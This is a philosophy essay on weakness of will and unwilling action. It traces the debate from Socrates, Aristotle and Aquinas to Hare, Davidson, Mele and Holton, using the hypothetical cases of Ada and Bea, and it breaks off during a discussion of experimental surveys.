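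The calculation assumes that a pain matters just as much whether it comes sooner or later. A man who simply cares less about tomorrow may know exactly how bad tomorrow's headache will be, so measuring it would not change his mind. Socrates rules out this possibility when he says that near and remote pleasures differ only in how pleasant they are, and nobody present challenges him.

### If pleasure is not the only good

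Socrates attacks hedonism in the *Gorgias*, and many readers think he adopts it here only because the crowd believes it. Pasnau argues that any other single value would work equally well, provided it is homogeneous, meaning that portions of it differ only in amount. He thinks a common scale is not enough, because everything he bought last year had a price, and he might still find shoes irresistible while knowing they were worth less than other things he could have bought.

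The substitution therefore fails if there are several kinds of good. In the course handout *Socrates on Weakness of Will*, Haslanger describes someone who judges it far better to give her lottery winnings to charity but spends them on a second home in the Caribbean. Unlike the donor who asks for the painful needle, she gets something from her choice that the alternative does not offer. She may know that the house is a lesser good, but the fact that it is a different good helps us understand why she buys it.

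Another difficulty remains even if hedonism is true. Socrates swaps "good" and "pleasant" in a description of what a man knows, but a man can recognise something under one description and not another, as Oedipus knew Jocasta as his wife but not as his mother. The argument therefore works only if the crowd's drinker himself thinks of good as pleasure. Pasnau goes further and holds that the drinker must see every choice in those terms, not merely agree to the theory when Socrates presses him. Few people do. Bea does not see an easy afternoon and a life in music as two amounts of the same thing, so this argument gives no reason to think her case is impossible.

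### Acting against knowledge and acting against belief

Socrates sets out to defend the power of knowledge, but at 358b–c he draws a broader conclusion, that nobody who knows *or thinks* that a better action is open to him will go on with the worse one. The claim about knowledge alone is fairly easy to defend. One can reserve the word "knowledge" for a grasp of the good so complete that it always guides action, and say that anyone who gives in to temptation lacked it. But this does not show that people never act against their beliefs about what is better.

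Pasnau doubts that Plato meant to show that people never yield to themselves. Socrates does say that yielding to oneself is nothing but ignorance, but Pasnau argues that Plato uses "nothing but" elsewhere to explain a thing, not to deny that it exists. On this reading, people do yield to themselves because they have not grasped what is ultimately valuable.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Mere Appearances*, Storey takes Socrates at his word. Storey's best evidence is what Socrates says about fear immediately afterwards. Socrates defines fear as an expectation of evil and infers that no one goes towards what he fears when he could go elsewhere. Fear is a standard example of a passion that overrides judgment, so if even fear follows a person's judgment about what is bad, the other passions presumably do too. Storey also defends Socrates against the complaint that he denies a familiar experience.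 Socrates accepts that people have the experience they call being overcome, but he rejects their explanation of it and offers another.

Storey's reading fits the words at 358b–d better, while Pasnau's restriction gives Socrates a conclusion that his argument can support. If Socrates thinks that nobody acts even against a belief, the drinker suggests why he still praises knowledge so highly. A week before, the drinker believed that drinking would be a mistake. He never acts against that belief, because he has lost it by the time the glass is in front of him. Socrates thinks that knowledge, unlike this belief, is not lost when a pleasure is near.

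### Can Socrates allow irrational desires?

The drinker in the table changes his mind twice and is never in conflict with himself. Singpurwalla thinks this leaves out much of what weakness of will is like. People feel ashamed while they are giving in, and afterwards they say that they did know better, not just that they should have, as they would after an ordinary mistake. She also asks why nearness should make a pleasure seem larger. Facts about eyesight explain why a near object looks bigger, but pleasures do not literally look like anything. Probably a pleasure seems better the more strongly it attracts us, and the attraction grows as the pleasure gets nearer. If so, Socrates' own diagnosis relies on an attraction that arises independently of reasoning.

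Brickhouse and Smith, in *Socratic Moral Psychology* (2010), likewise hold that for Socrates emotions, desires and appetites can lead a person into error. According to Singpurwalla, they think these states do this by changing what the person believes, so he still does what he thinks best at the time. Gómez-Lobo, reviewing the book, notes that Aristotle clearly attributes to Socrates the doctrine that only a cognitive failure explains wrongdoing, which Brickhouse and Smith reject. In *Socrates on the Emotions*, they accept that Socrates treats emotions as partly made up of beliefs, but argue that he also has ways of dealing with them other than reasoning.

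Singpurwalla objects that a bare craving represents nothing as good or bad, so she finds it hard to see how it could alter a belief about value, or why knowledge should always defeat it. Brickhouse and Smith reply to the second point that strong cravings would have prevented a person from acquiring knowledge in the first place. Singpurwalla prefers the view that an irrational desire is itself a belief, formed by trusting how good something appears. It resists argument, much as a stick in water goes on looking bent, but enough evidence can remove it. On this view, the drinker believes both that he should stop and that he should go on. The more vivid belief holds his attention and moves him to act, and the other explains his shame.

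This is truer to experience, but it weakens Socrates' position, because the drinker now acts against one of his beliefs about what is best while he still holds it. Storey avoids this by assuming that nobody knowingly holds contradictory beliefs. Without that assumption, Socrates can say only that we always act on *some* belief about what is best, and the crowd could have accepted this without changing its view much.

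In *Sex, Wealth, & Courage* (2018), Storey argues that appetites cause so much trouble because only pleasures such as those of food, drink and sex look better than they are. Protagoras later has to admit that going to war is more pleasant for a brave man than staying away, which hardly anybody would guess from how it looks.

### The divided soul

Haslanger reduces the denial of akrasia to two premises: people desire to do what they judge to be best overall, and they do what they desire to do when they can. In Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates appears to give up the first premise. He says that thirst is a desire for drink and not for good drink, and he warns his companions not to be put off by the objection that everyone desires good things.

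Socrates then argues that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. An archer, for example, pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls the string with the other. Some thirsty people refuse to drink, so one thing in them urges them to drink and another, which comes from reasoning, holds them back. Socrates concludes that reason and appetite are different parts of the soul. He finds a third part, spirit, in the story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses and longed to look but was also disgusted. Leontius covered his face for a while, then ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and told his eyes, "ye wretches", to take their fill. He was angry with his own desire, so Socrates infers that anger cannot be one of the appetites.

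Leontius is an example of what the crowd in the *Protagoras* describes, which suggests that Plato changed his mind. Singpurwalla thinks he changed it less than it appears. In Book X of the *Republic*, Socrates says that one part of us goes on believing an optical illusion after another part has measured the object, and he compares this with conflict over what to do. Appetite might then hold beliefs about what is good, based on appearances. But even on her reading, Leontius does something that he condemns by his own reasoning as he does it.

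### Aristotle's account of the ignorance

Book 7 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* takes up the dispute with the same image of knowledge dragged about like a slave. Aristotle says Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts", since the weak-willed man does not think, before the passion takes hold, that he should act as he does. If he acts through ignorance, Aristotle says, we must ask what kind. Aristotle rejects the compromise that such a man has only an opinion rather than knowledge, because some people hold their opinions as firmly as others hold what they know. And if the opinion were weak, we would sympathise with him for dropping it, but we blame him.

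Aristotle also distinguishes the self-indulgent man, who pursues the present pleasure because he thinks he should, from the weak-willed man, who pursues it even though he doesn't think he should. This distinction is a problem for Socrates, because his drinker, who sees a gain of 1, thinks he should drink and is therefore self-indulgent rather than weak-willed, at least for that evening.

Aristotle's solution in Book 7 starts from the difference between having knowledge and using it. A person can know something without having it in mind. Acting against knowledge would be strange only if the person were using it at the time.

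Practical knowledge also involves both general and particular premises. A man may know that dry food is good for every human being, that he is human, and that food of a certain kind is dry. He will still go wrong if he does not know that the food in front of him is of that kind, or knows it but is not thinking of it.

Aristotle says that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. He thinks a man in the grip of passion is in a similar condition, since anger and sexual desire visibly alter the body. The man may say all the right things, but this does not prove that he fully knows them. Drunk men can recite the verses of Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they do not yet understand. Aristotle also compares the weak-willed man's words to those of an actor.

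Finally, Aristotle describes how the action comes about, using what philosophers now call practical syllogisms, in which a general premise and a particular premise lead to an action. Anyone who believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this thing is sweet, must taste it at once if nothing prevents him. The weak-willed man has two syllogisms available, one that leads him to taste and one that forbids it. Aristotle does not spell out the second, so the rule about mealtimes below is an illustration.

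| | Forbids tasting | Invites tasting |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | One must not taste sweet things between meals | Everything sweet is pleasant |
| Particular premise | This is a sweet thing, and it is between meals | This is sweet |
| What follows | He leaves it alone, if he uses both premises | He tastes it, if appetite is present |

The man notices that the thing is sweet, appetite moves his limbs, and he eats. Only his appetite opposes the rule, since his belief that sweet things are pleasant does not contradict it. Aristotle infers that, in a way, the man acts under the influence of reasoning, and that animals cannot be weak-willed because they have no general beliefs.

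Aristotle's account is less clear in its details than in its outline. He says that a man under the influence of passion either lacks the last premise or has it only in the way that a drunk man reciting Empedocles has the verses. If the rule were just that one must not taste sweet things, the particular premise for both tasting and abstaining would be "this is sweet", which the man already uses when he tastes. So he must be failing to connect the thing in front of him with the rule, for example by overlooking the time of day when the rule depends on it. *On Becoming Fearful Quickly* (Lightbody 2023) distinguishes two schools of interpretation. Amélie Rorty leads the school that holds that passion befuddles the man generally, and Terence Irwin leads the "particularist" school. The comparison with drunkenness suggests general befuddlement, but the syllogisms suggest a failure over one particular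 fact.

### How far Aristotle agrees with Socrates

Aristotle concludes that Socrates' position seems to follow after all, because passion overcomes only perceptual knowledge of the particular case, not knowledge in the strict sense. He means the concession seriously, since nobody in his account acts against knowledge they are fully using.

Aristotle disagrees with Socrates about why someone takes a drink he would do better to refuse. Socrates thinks the man drinks because he falsely believes that drinking is better. Aristotle thinks appetite moves him to drink, and that passion also makes him ignorant. This ignorance need not involve a false belief, since the man has only stopped attending to something he knows. It wears off as drunkenness does, and Aristotle leaves it to natural scientists to explain how.

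Lightbody thinks Socrates could borrow the bodily part of Aristotle's account. Aristotle compares the weak-willed to people who get drunk quickly on little wine. Similarly, a coward might be frightened quickly by a small danger because his earlier choices have damaged his ability to measure threats.

Neither philosopher deals convincingly with a calm person who gives in. Haslanger describes someone who smokes a cigarette with her morning coffee while still thinking it would be best not to. She is not confused, and she can see that this is a cigarette. Aristotle would have to answer that she is reciting words she does not fully grasp. But he offers no way to tell reciting from knowing in a case like hers, apart from the fact that she smokes. If that is the only evidence, no example could count against him. R. M. Hare and Donald Davidson, who reopened the dispute in the twentieth century, disagreed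 about whether such a person is possible.

### What remains if nobody acts against a settled judgment

If Socrates is right, Bea thinks signing is best when she signs, because an easy afternoon looks large and the years without music look small. Case B would also be impossible, because Ada could not go on intentionally accepting engagements while judging that she ought to be preparing for the law. Aristotle discusses a similar case from Sophocles, in which Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to deceive a sick man, but Neoptolemus finds that he cannot bear to lie. Aristotle says that if weakness of will makes a man abandon any opinion whatever, then it is sometimes good, as it is in Neoptolemus. Socrates would have to say that Neoptolemus had changed his mind.

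Case A needs no revision, because Ada does what she thinks best in that case. If akrasia never occurs, only error, force or bad luck can keep a person from doing what she wants.

Socrates' argument does not show that a mistaken person acts against his will. Socrates says at 358c that no one willingly goes towards what is bad or towards what he thinks is bad, but the argument about pleasure supports only the claim about what he *thinks* is bad. Someone who takes a bad thing for a good one feels no reluctance, so he is unwilling only if his action frustrates some desire he has. Blackson (2015), in *Two Interpretations of Socratic Intellectualism*, describes two views of whether he has such a desire. On Penner and Rowe's view, the drinker frustrates his standing desire for the good. Blackson thinks it more likely that for Socrates all motivation comes from beliefs about what is good, with no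 standing desire behind them. His evidence is that Socrates explains giving in to pleasure by a false belief and says that fear *is* an expectation of evil. In the simplest version of this view, the drinker's only motive is his belief that drinking is better, and he does exactly what it moves him to do. Calling him unwilling would require a further theory, such as Penner's, about which action a person really desires.

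In the story, Ada most wants to play music, so choosing law frustrates a desire she has. Her position is worse if akrasia, acting against one's own judgment, is impossible. She will then take the law job whenever she is free to, until something changes her belief about what she wants or her view that she should choose on that basis. If akrasia is possible, she might drift into a career as a cellist while still believing that she wants to be a lawyer.

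## When a mistake makes an action unwilling

Socrates argues that wrongdoers do not want what they do, and concludes directly that they do it unwillingly. Aristotle makes that inference much harder to defend in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He begins Book 3 by observing that people praise and blame voluntary actions but pardon involuntary ones, and sometimes pity the agent, so lawgivers need to distinguish the two. He accepts that a mistake can make an action unwilling, but only if it is of a fairly narrow kind.

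### Ignorance that excuses

For Aristotle, an action is voluntary if it originates in the agent and he is aware of the particular circumstances, even if he does not like doing it. Nobody throws cargo overboard for its own sake, but in a storm any sensible man does so to save himself and his crew. Aristotle thinks such actions are more voluntary than not, because we should judge whether an action is voluntary by the moment when the agent acts.

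Ignorance excuses an agent only if he acts *through* it, meaning that his ignorance explains what he does. A man who is drunk or in a rage may not know what he is doing, but the drink or the rage explains his behaviour, so he merely acts *in* ignorance. The weak-willed man, whom Aristotle compares to a drunk in Book 7, seems to act in ignorance too. In Book 5, Aristotle excuses mistakes that people make through ignorance, but not those they make in ignorance because of a passion that is neither natural nor human. He also reports that lawgivers double the penalties for drunkenness, since the offender could have stayed sober.

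The ignorance must also concern particulars. Aristotle's examples include someone who takes her son for an enemy, someone who thinks a sharp spear has a button on its point, and someone who lets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Wicked people do not know what they ought to do, but he says that this sort of ignorance makes people bad and does not excuse them. An heir who poisons his uncle because he thinks an inheritance is worth a murder acts voluntarily, since he knows who is drinking and what is in the cup. A nurse who hands over the same cup, believing that it contains medicine, acts unwillingly if she regrets it when she finds out. If she does not regret it, her action is only "not voluntary".

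### What the wicked wish for

The heir could still use Socrates' defence and say he never wanted to commit a murder that was bad for him. Aristotle addresses the underlying question in chapter 4 of Book 3, where he asks whether wish (*boulēsis*, the noun that goes with *boulesthai*) is for the good or for the apparent good. Both answers seem wrong to him. If wish is for the good, a man who chooses badly does not wish for what he chooses. If it is for the apparent good, nothing is by nature an object of wish, and each person wishes for whatever seems good to him.

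Aristotle answers that the object of wish is, without qualification, the good, but for each person it is whatever appears good to them. He compares this to food, since truly wholesome things are wholesome for a healthy body, while other things may be wholesome for a sick one. Similarly, a good man wishes for what is truly worth wishing for, because he judges correctly, while a bad man may wish for anything at all.

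This answer blocks Socrates' conclusion that the tyrant Archelaus does not want the murders he orders. That conclusion depends on the Reality thesis, that people desire only what is in fact good for them. Aristotle makes the real good the standard for wishes but does not require every wish to meet it. Archelaus wishes for the throne because it seems good to him, so he does what he wishes. If he is wrong about its value, he is wrong about what to choose, and that kind of mistake does not excuse him.

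In the next chapter, Aristotle considers the objection that nobody controls how things appear to him. He replies that people are partly responsible for what seems good to them, because they are partly responsible for their characters, which they form through how they act. A man who has become unjust cannot stop being unjust at will, just as he cannot call back a stone he has thrown, but he could have avoided becoming unjust. Aristotle adds that if bad people were excused because they don't control what seems good to them, virtue would be no more voluntary than vice. Socrates could resist this last point, because he thinks the wrongdoer is unwilling in that he fails to get what he wants, whereas the good man gets it. The argument of chapter 4 is therefore more damaging.

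Part of the disagreement is about the word *akōn*, which Barney suspects Aristotle of deliberately narrowing.

### Aquinas's test

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave a more systematic account in *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He sorts ignorance by its relation to the will. In one example, a man who wants to kill an enemy shoots at what he takes for a stag and hits the enemy. He did not know what he was doing, but he would have done it anyway. In another, a man takes proper precautions before shooting an arrow but kills a passer-by he did not know was on the road, and he would not have shot if he had known.

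| Kind of ignorance | Example | Would he have acted if he had known? | Is the ignorance voluntary? | The act is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concomitant | He kills an enemy, thinking it is a stag | Yes | It makes no difference | Not voluntary |
| Consequent | He avoids finding out, or neglects to | No | Yes | Involuntary only in a certain respect |
| Antecedent | He takes care, but kills a passer-by | No | No | Involuntary |

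Consequent ignorance comes in several forms. Some people prefer not to know, so that they have an excuse or nothing holds them back, and Aquinas calls this "affected ignorance". Others could consider what they are doing, but passion or habit stops them. Still others never take the trouble to learn what they ought to know.

Only antecedent ignorance makes an act involuntary without qualification, because the agent did not choose to be ignorant and his ignorance leads him to act against his will. The man who unknowingly kills his enemy does nothing he opposes. The negligent man may do something he opposes, but he is in a way willing to be ignorant.

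### One action under several descriptions

The nurse's handing over the cup and her poisoning the patient are one action, but she knows only that she is handing over a cup. Twentieth-century philosophers developed this point into a theory of intentional action. In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm to pump water into a house's supply and poison the inhabitants. "Moving his arm", "pumping water" and "poisoning the inhabitants" all describe what he is doing, and she asks which of them describe something he does intentionally.

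The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains Anscombe's view with the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father. Both are the same blow, which is intentional under the description "striking this man" but not under "striking my father". Donald Davidson disagreed with Anscombe on much, including whether reasons cause actions, but Hunter notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson accepted this part of her account.

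Davidson (2001) argues in *Essays on Actions and Events* that whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. If actions were intentional or unintentional in themselves, this one killing would be both. Whether someone *did* a thing, however, does not depend on the description. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, has still sunk the *Bismarck*, although he did not mean to. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of whatever he does intentionally under at least one description.

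Desires raise a similar difficulty. When a reader asked whether Oedipus intended to kill his father, Smith (2012) replied that the answer depends on the distinction between *de dicto* and *de re*. A *de dicto* desire is for something under a certain description, and a *de re* desire is for the thing itself, however anyone describes it. Oedipus wants to marry his mother *de re* but not *de dicto*. Someone can also want a thing under a description without wanting the thing that fits it. For example, a patient may want whichever drug will cure her without wanting the drug that would, because she has never heard of it or thinks it is poison.

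Getting what one wants is also different from getting it intentionally. Davidson changes the legend so that Oedipus is hurrying along the road to kill his father when an old man blocks his way. He kills the old man to get past, and the old man turns out to be his father. Oedipus wanted to kill his father, and this desire caused him to do it, but he did not do it intentionally. Ada's position in case B is similar, though happier. She accepts each engagement intentionally and ends up with the life she most wants, but she never sets out to get what she most wants.

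### What kind of mistake does Ada make?

In case A, Ada follows the rule that, of two equally worthwhile careers, she should take the one she wants more, and she falsely believes that she wants law more. The rule is sensible, so her mistake looks like ignorance of a particular. Her conclusion about what to choose is also wrong, but so is the nurse's conclusion that she ought to hand over the cup. Archelaus is different because his rule is wrong. He could know every fact about his rivals and his own desires and still think that power is worth a murder.

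When Aristotle asks how anyone could fail to know himself, he is explaining why nobody could be ignorant of who is acting. This does not exclude Ada, because she knows that she is the one signing. His list also includes the end of the action, and his example is a man who thinks that what he does will keep someone safe. Ada similarly thinks that signing will give her the career she most wants.

Ada can be ignorant of her strongest desire as she might be ignorant of any other fact on which her choice depends, because she looks for that desire and reasons from what she believes she has found. Most people, most of the time, don't reason from facts about their desires, which is a better reason to doubt that her mistake belongs on the list. For Aristotle, we deliberate about means, and wish supplies the end. A doctor's desire to heal people guides his thinking, but he doesn't ask whether he has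 it and then reason from the answer. This may be why Aristotle never mentions ignorance of one's own desires.

By Aquinas's test, whether Ada takes the job against her will depends on details that the story leaves open. If she would have taken it for the salary even had she known that she preferred music, her ignorance is concomitant, and the job is no more against her will than the enemy's death is against the hunter's. If she suspects the truth but avoids thinking about it because her parents are lawyers, her ignorance is affected. But if she asked herself honestly what she wanted, took reasonable care over the answer and would have turned the firm down had she known, she acted unwillingly, like the man who shot the passer-by.

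### Does it matter whether she regrets it?

Aristotle holds that an action done through ignorance is unwilling only if the agent later regrets it. Two women might sign identical contracts in identical states of mind, both unaware that they have always wanted to play music. If one realises this at forty and grieves over having signed, while the other never finds out, then by his standard only the first acted unwillingly. This is hard to reconcile with his own remark that we should call an action voluntary or involuntary with reference to the moment of acting.

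Aquinas mentions regret only in an objection, where he cites John of Damascus for the view that involuntary acts always involve sadness. His own test is what the agent would have done with the relevant knowledge, and it gives the same result for both women. On this test, regret is evidence that an action was unwilling, but it isn't very reliable. Ada might discover her mistake after twenty years, when she has grown fond of the law, and be glad that she made it. Or the hours might make her regret joining the firm. Aquinas's test is better on this point, although regret does show something that "she would not have signed" leaves out.

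### Willing under one description

Ada's signing has several descriptions, and she intends it under some of them.

| Description | True of what she does? | Does she believe it? | Does she do it intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the law job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving up a career in music | Yes | Yes | She foresees it, but it is not her reason |
| Giving up what she most wants | Yes | No | No |
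| Doing what she most wants | No | Yes | No, because she does not do it |

The last row follows a point that Ferrero, in *Intention*, makes about Davidson's theory. Suppose someone flips a switch to light a room, but the bulb has burnt out. She flips the switch intentionally, but she does not intentionally light the room, because she does not light it at all. Ferrero also asks how to classify effects that an agent foresees but does not act to bring about. For example, an electrician who only wants to test a circuit may know that she will also light up the room. Ada's loss of music is an effect of this kind. She knows that she is giving music up, and she accepts this because she thinks it is the smaller loss.

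Ada therefore takes the law job willingly under that description, but there is no description under which she gets what she most wants. This makes her worse off than Oedipus at his wedding, since he wants to marry the queen and does marry her. Ada wants to play music, described as playing music, and she also wants to do whatever she most wants. Both desires require a career in music, and the law job is not one, however it is described. It may still give her other things she wants, such as interesting work.

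### Is a frustrated desire enough?

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that Ada acts unwillingly. People often act willingly and fail to get what they want, as the woman with the burnt-out bulb did when she flipped the switch. Barney points out that, by Aristotle's standards, Archelaus acts voluntarily simply because he does as he sees fit. By the same standards, Ada acts voluntarily too.

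Barney's defence of Plato's looser notion of unwilling action suggests one reply. On her reading, a person falls short of a higher threshold of free agency, which she thinks we would be more likely to call autonomy, if the desires he acts on do not match his ultimate aim. The reply suits Ada better than it suits the tyrant, because she herself decided to choose by what she most wants, while he may deny that he has any such aim. But it concedes that Ada's action is willing in the ordinary sense, and calls it unwilling only by a second, more demanding standard.

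A stronger reply needs only the ordinary sense. The critic is right that a frustrated desire is not enough. In Aquinas's account, the agent's ignorance must also lead her to do something contrary to her will. The woman at the switch has nothing against flipping a switch that does not work. Oedipus, however, is strongly opposed to killing his father, so he kills him unwillingly even though he strikes the old man on purpose. Ada is like Oedipus if she would have refused to sign had she known she was giving up what she most wants. By her own rule, she would have refused. In signing, she therefore takes the law job willingly but gives up what she most wants unwillingly.

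Regret distinguishes Oedipus from the woman at the switch, who is at most annoyed. It also suggests that a small mistake about one's desires may not make an action unwilling. If Ada wanted music only slightly more than law, she might hardly care when she learned of her mistake, and it would be an exaggeration to say that she had acted against her will.

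## Modern accounts of weakness of will

In case A, Ada gives up what she most wants because she follows her judgment. Socrates thought nobody could hold such a judgment and still intentionally do something else.

### Hare on judging and doing

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare sides with Socrates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument begins with the purpose of judgments about what one ought to do.

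1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to refuse the firm's offer" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me refuse".
4. So anyone who assents to the judgment also assents to the command.
5. Sincerely assenting to a command addressed to oneself involves carrying it out, if the time has come and one is able to.

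If Bea is able to refuse the offer and signs anyway, it follows that she does not really judge that she ought to refuse. Hare calls step 5 a tautology, so he is claiming more than that her signature is good evidence of what she thinks. Step 2 is also open to question. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hare sometimes uses weaker words than "entail", although his conclusion requires the judgment to entail the command. If the judgment merely supported the command, Bea could accept the judgment without accepting the command.

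Hare explains people who seem to act against such judgments in two ways. Some cannot do otherwise, like Medea, who in his view is helpless against her passions. Others use "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense. A man who says he ought to stop drinking, while pouring another glass, may mean only that most people would say he ought to. This second explanation could fit Ada in case B. When she says she ought to be preparing for the law, she may just be repeating what her parents think. In that case she does not herself think law best, so she is not acting against her judgment.

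J. L. Austin describes a case of giving in to temptation that involves neither helplessness nor insincerity. The ice cream at High Table is divided into one portion per diner, and he is tempted to take two and does. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the ice cream or wolf it down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he writes. Hare could insist that Austin was helpless or insincere, but Hare's only evidence would be that Austin took a second portion.

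Judgments about what is best have a special connection with action. If they had none, Hare says, choosing what one thinks worst would be no odder than thinking one nearby stone the roundest and picking up another. Michael Bratman adds that deliberating about what is best would then be like deliberating about what is chic, which affects only the choices of people who care about being chic.

### Davidson's two principles

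Davidson tried to keep the connection and allow for akrasia as well. In a paper of 1970, he states two principles about any two actions, *a* and *b*:

- **P1.** An agent who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks he is free to do either, will do *a* if he intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** An agent who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.

P2 links judging to wanting, and P1 links wanting to acting. Bea judges that refusing the offer is better than signing. By P2 she wants to refuse more than she wants to sign, and by P1 she will refuse if she intentionally does either. But she intentionally signs, so the two principles seem to imply that people like her cannot exist. Davidson says he is absolutely certain that they do.

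His solution depends on the words "all things considered" in his definition of akrasia. When Bea deliberates, she first makes judgments such as "in light of the trouble it saves, signing is better" and "in light of what I want from life, refusing is better". These do not contradict each other, because each is relative to a particular reason. She can then weigh all her reasons and judge that, in light of all of them, refusing is better. Davidson points out that this is still a conditional judgment, about what her reasons favour. The unconditional judgment, "refusing is better", does not follow logically from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the akratic agent to Hercule Poirot, who may recognise that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

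P2 applies only to unconditional judgments. Bea can therefore judge that her reasons as a whole favour refusing, yet conclude unconditionally that signing is better. P1 and P2 then correctly predict that she signs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain how this might happen to someone tempted by a cake. She judges that leaving the cake is best given all her reasons, including her health, but that eating it is best given only how delicious it is. She bases her unconditional judgment on the second judgment and eats the cake.

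Davidson still considers her irrational, although she has not contradicted herself. She has broken his principle of continence, under which people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to eat the cake but no sufficient reason to eat it rather than leave it, so she cannot fully make sense of her own action.

### Acting against an unconditional judgment

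Bratman's example of Sam is a case this solution leaves out. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head early the next morning. A friend asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam answers that he isn't stupid enough to think that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam is still waiting to draw his conclusion, as Poirot is. If he has drawn it, P1 and P2 cannot both be true.

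Davidson's defenders might say that Sam changes his mind while he drinks and changes it back in the morning. The psychologist George Ainslie provides some support for this, arguing that a reward becomes disproportionately attractive as it gets closer, so a person's preferences can reverse at the door of a bar. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, replies with the example of a divorce lawyer who knows salacious stories about a famous client. She has excellent reasons to keep them to herself and has often resisted telling them. At a party she finally tells one, and regrets it at once. If she changed her mind, she gave up a well-founded judgment for reasons she could see were bad, without learning anything new, and returned to it a moment later. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and akrasia is the simpler explanation.

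Tenenbaum's reply works best when a judgment is both stable and well founded. Ada's judgment in case B has lasted three years, but it rests on a mistake about herself, so it is less clear that she still holds it whenever she accepts an engagement.

Alfred Mele accepts that people like Sam exist and rejects P2. In his view, a person can want something out of proportion to how highly they value it, partly because rewards that seem close have too much influence. Sam wants the wine more than a clear head, even though he values a clear head more.

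### Is Sam able to stop?

If desires can overpower judgment in this way, it is hard to say how Sam differs from someone who drinks compulsively. Gary Watson raised this challenge in 1977, and Tappolet's survey *Weakness of Will* reconstructs his argument. If Sam could have resisted the wine, we need to explain why he did not. If he chose not to, he had changed his mind about what was best, and was reckless rather than akratic. If he did not try hard enough, either he thought the effort was not worth making, which is again a change of mind, or he underestimated the effort needed, which is a different kind of mistake. Watson concludes that Sam was unable to resist. He accepts that people intentionally act against their better judgment, but denies that they do so freely.

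Watson still distinguishes weakness from compulsion. Someone with normal self-control could have resisted a desire like Sam's, and Sam is to blame for not having developed or maintained that much control. Even someone with normal self-control could not resist a compulsive desire.

Mele replies that Watson's list of explanations is incomplete. Sam may think the effort to resist is worth making and be able to make it, but not want to make it enough. He could put the bottle away or picture the next morning vividly, and either might weaken the craving. His motivation to try can be weaker than the value he places on trying, just as his desire for a clear head can be weaker than the value he places on having one. On this account, the fact that Sam gave in to his desire does not show that he could not have resisted it.

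Critics can ask whether Sam was free to want to try harder. Sarah Buss and Tenenbaum raise this worry about agents who are horrified by what they find themselves doing. Mele has no simple test for telling such people from ordinary weak-willed ones. But Watson's argument would have to show that no free agent could fail in the way Mele describes, and it does not.

August Gorman develops another difference, which Watson noticed. People usually act on a desire in order to satisfy it, whereas someone who acts compulsively only wants to get rid of it. By that standard, Ada in case B is not compulsive, because she accepts engagements in order to play, and playing does not make her want to play less.

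### Holton on broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, and that philosophers had been describing something else. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. For example, someone who expects to feel lazy on Tuesday might resolve on Monday to run five miles the next day. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg, since it is then reasonable to give up the plan.

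Holton's weak-willed agent need not act against her judgment, because she may have persuaded herself by Tuesday that running is a bad idea. Conversely, a smoker who thinks it would be best to quit, but has never resolved to, is akratic but not weak-willed. Bea is akratic, but by Holton's standard she is weak-willed only if she had resolved to turn down offers like this one. The same goes for Ada in case B, who may never have resolved to send an application.

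Tenenbaum objects that breaking a resolution is not always a fault. A man with anorexic tendencies resolves to eat no more desserts. When one arrives, he decides that he should enjoy himself more, and eats it. Holton can answer that this man was right to reconsider, so he is not weak-willed. But Tenenbaum thinks that when reconsidering is irrational, the person is acting against his judgment that he should not rely on what he thinks in the moment, so Holton's weakness of will would be a kind of akrasia.

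Alison McIntyre takes the more moderate view that anyone who gives in to the very inclination a resolution was meant to defeat has failed at managing herself, but that the failing can be minor. It would be minor, for example, in someone who drinks after resolving to go two days without water just to see what it felt like. McIntyre also thinks it is usually better to break a resolution while admitting that one should keep it than to make up an excuse.

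### How people use the phrase

Holton claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". Mele tested this on university students. He first asked them to define the phrase. About 15% mentioned doing something one knew or believed one shouldn't, and only one student, about 1.4%, mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. When Mele gave students a choice of definitions, 49% chose acting against a belief, 33% acting against a decision, and 18% said neither was more accurate.

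He then told students about Joe, who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to stop smoking but never manages to decide to stop, and smokes the next morning. In one group, 80% agreed that Joe "displays some weakness of will". When Mele presented the statement that Joe does *not* display *any* weakness of will, only 58% disagreed. On a plain yes-or-no question, 73% said he displays some.

May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, criticise the story and the questions. Joe says he will have to psych himself up to make the decision, so readers may think he has resolved to decide and then broken that resolution. And displaying "some" weakness is a very low bar. They ran an experiment of their own with 97 participants, most of them students, each of whom read one of four stories:

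- Newman thinks it best to diet, resolves to do so, and eats donuts.
- Christabel thinks an affair would be wrong and disastrous, but plans it and goes ahead.
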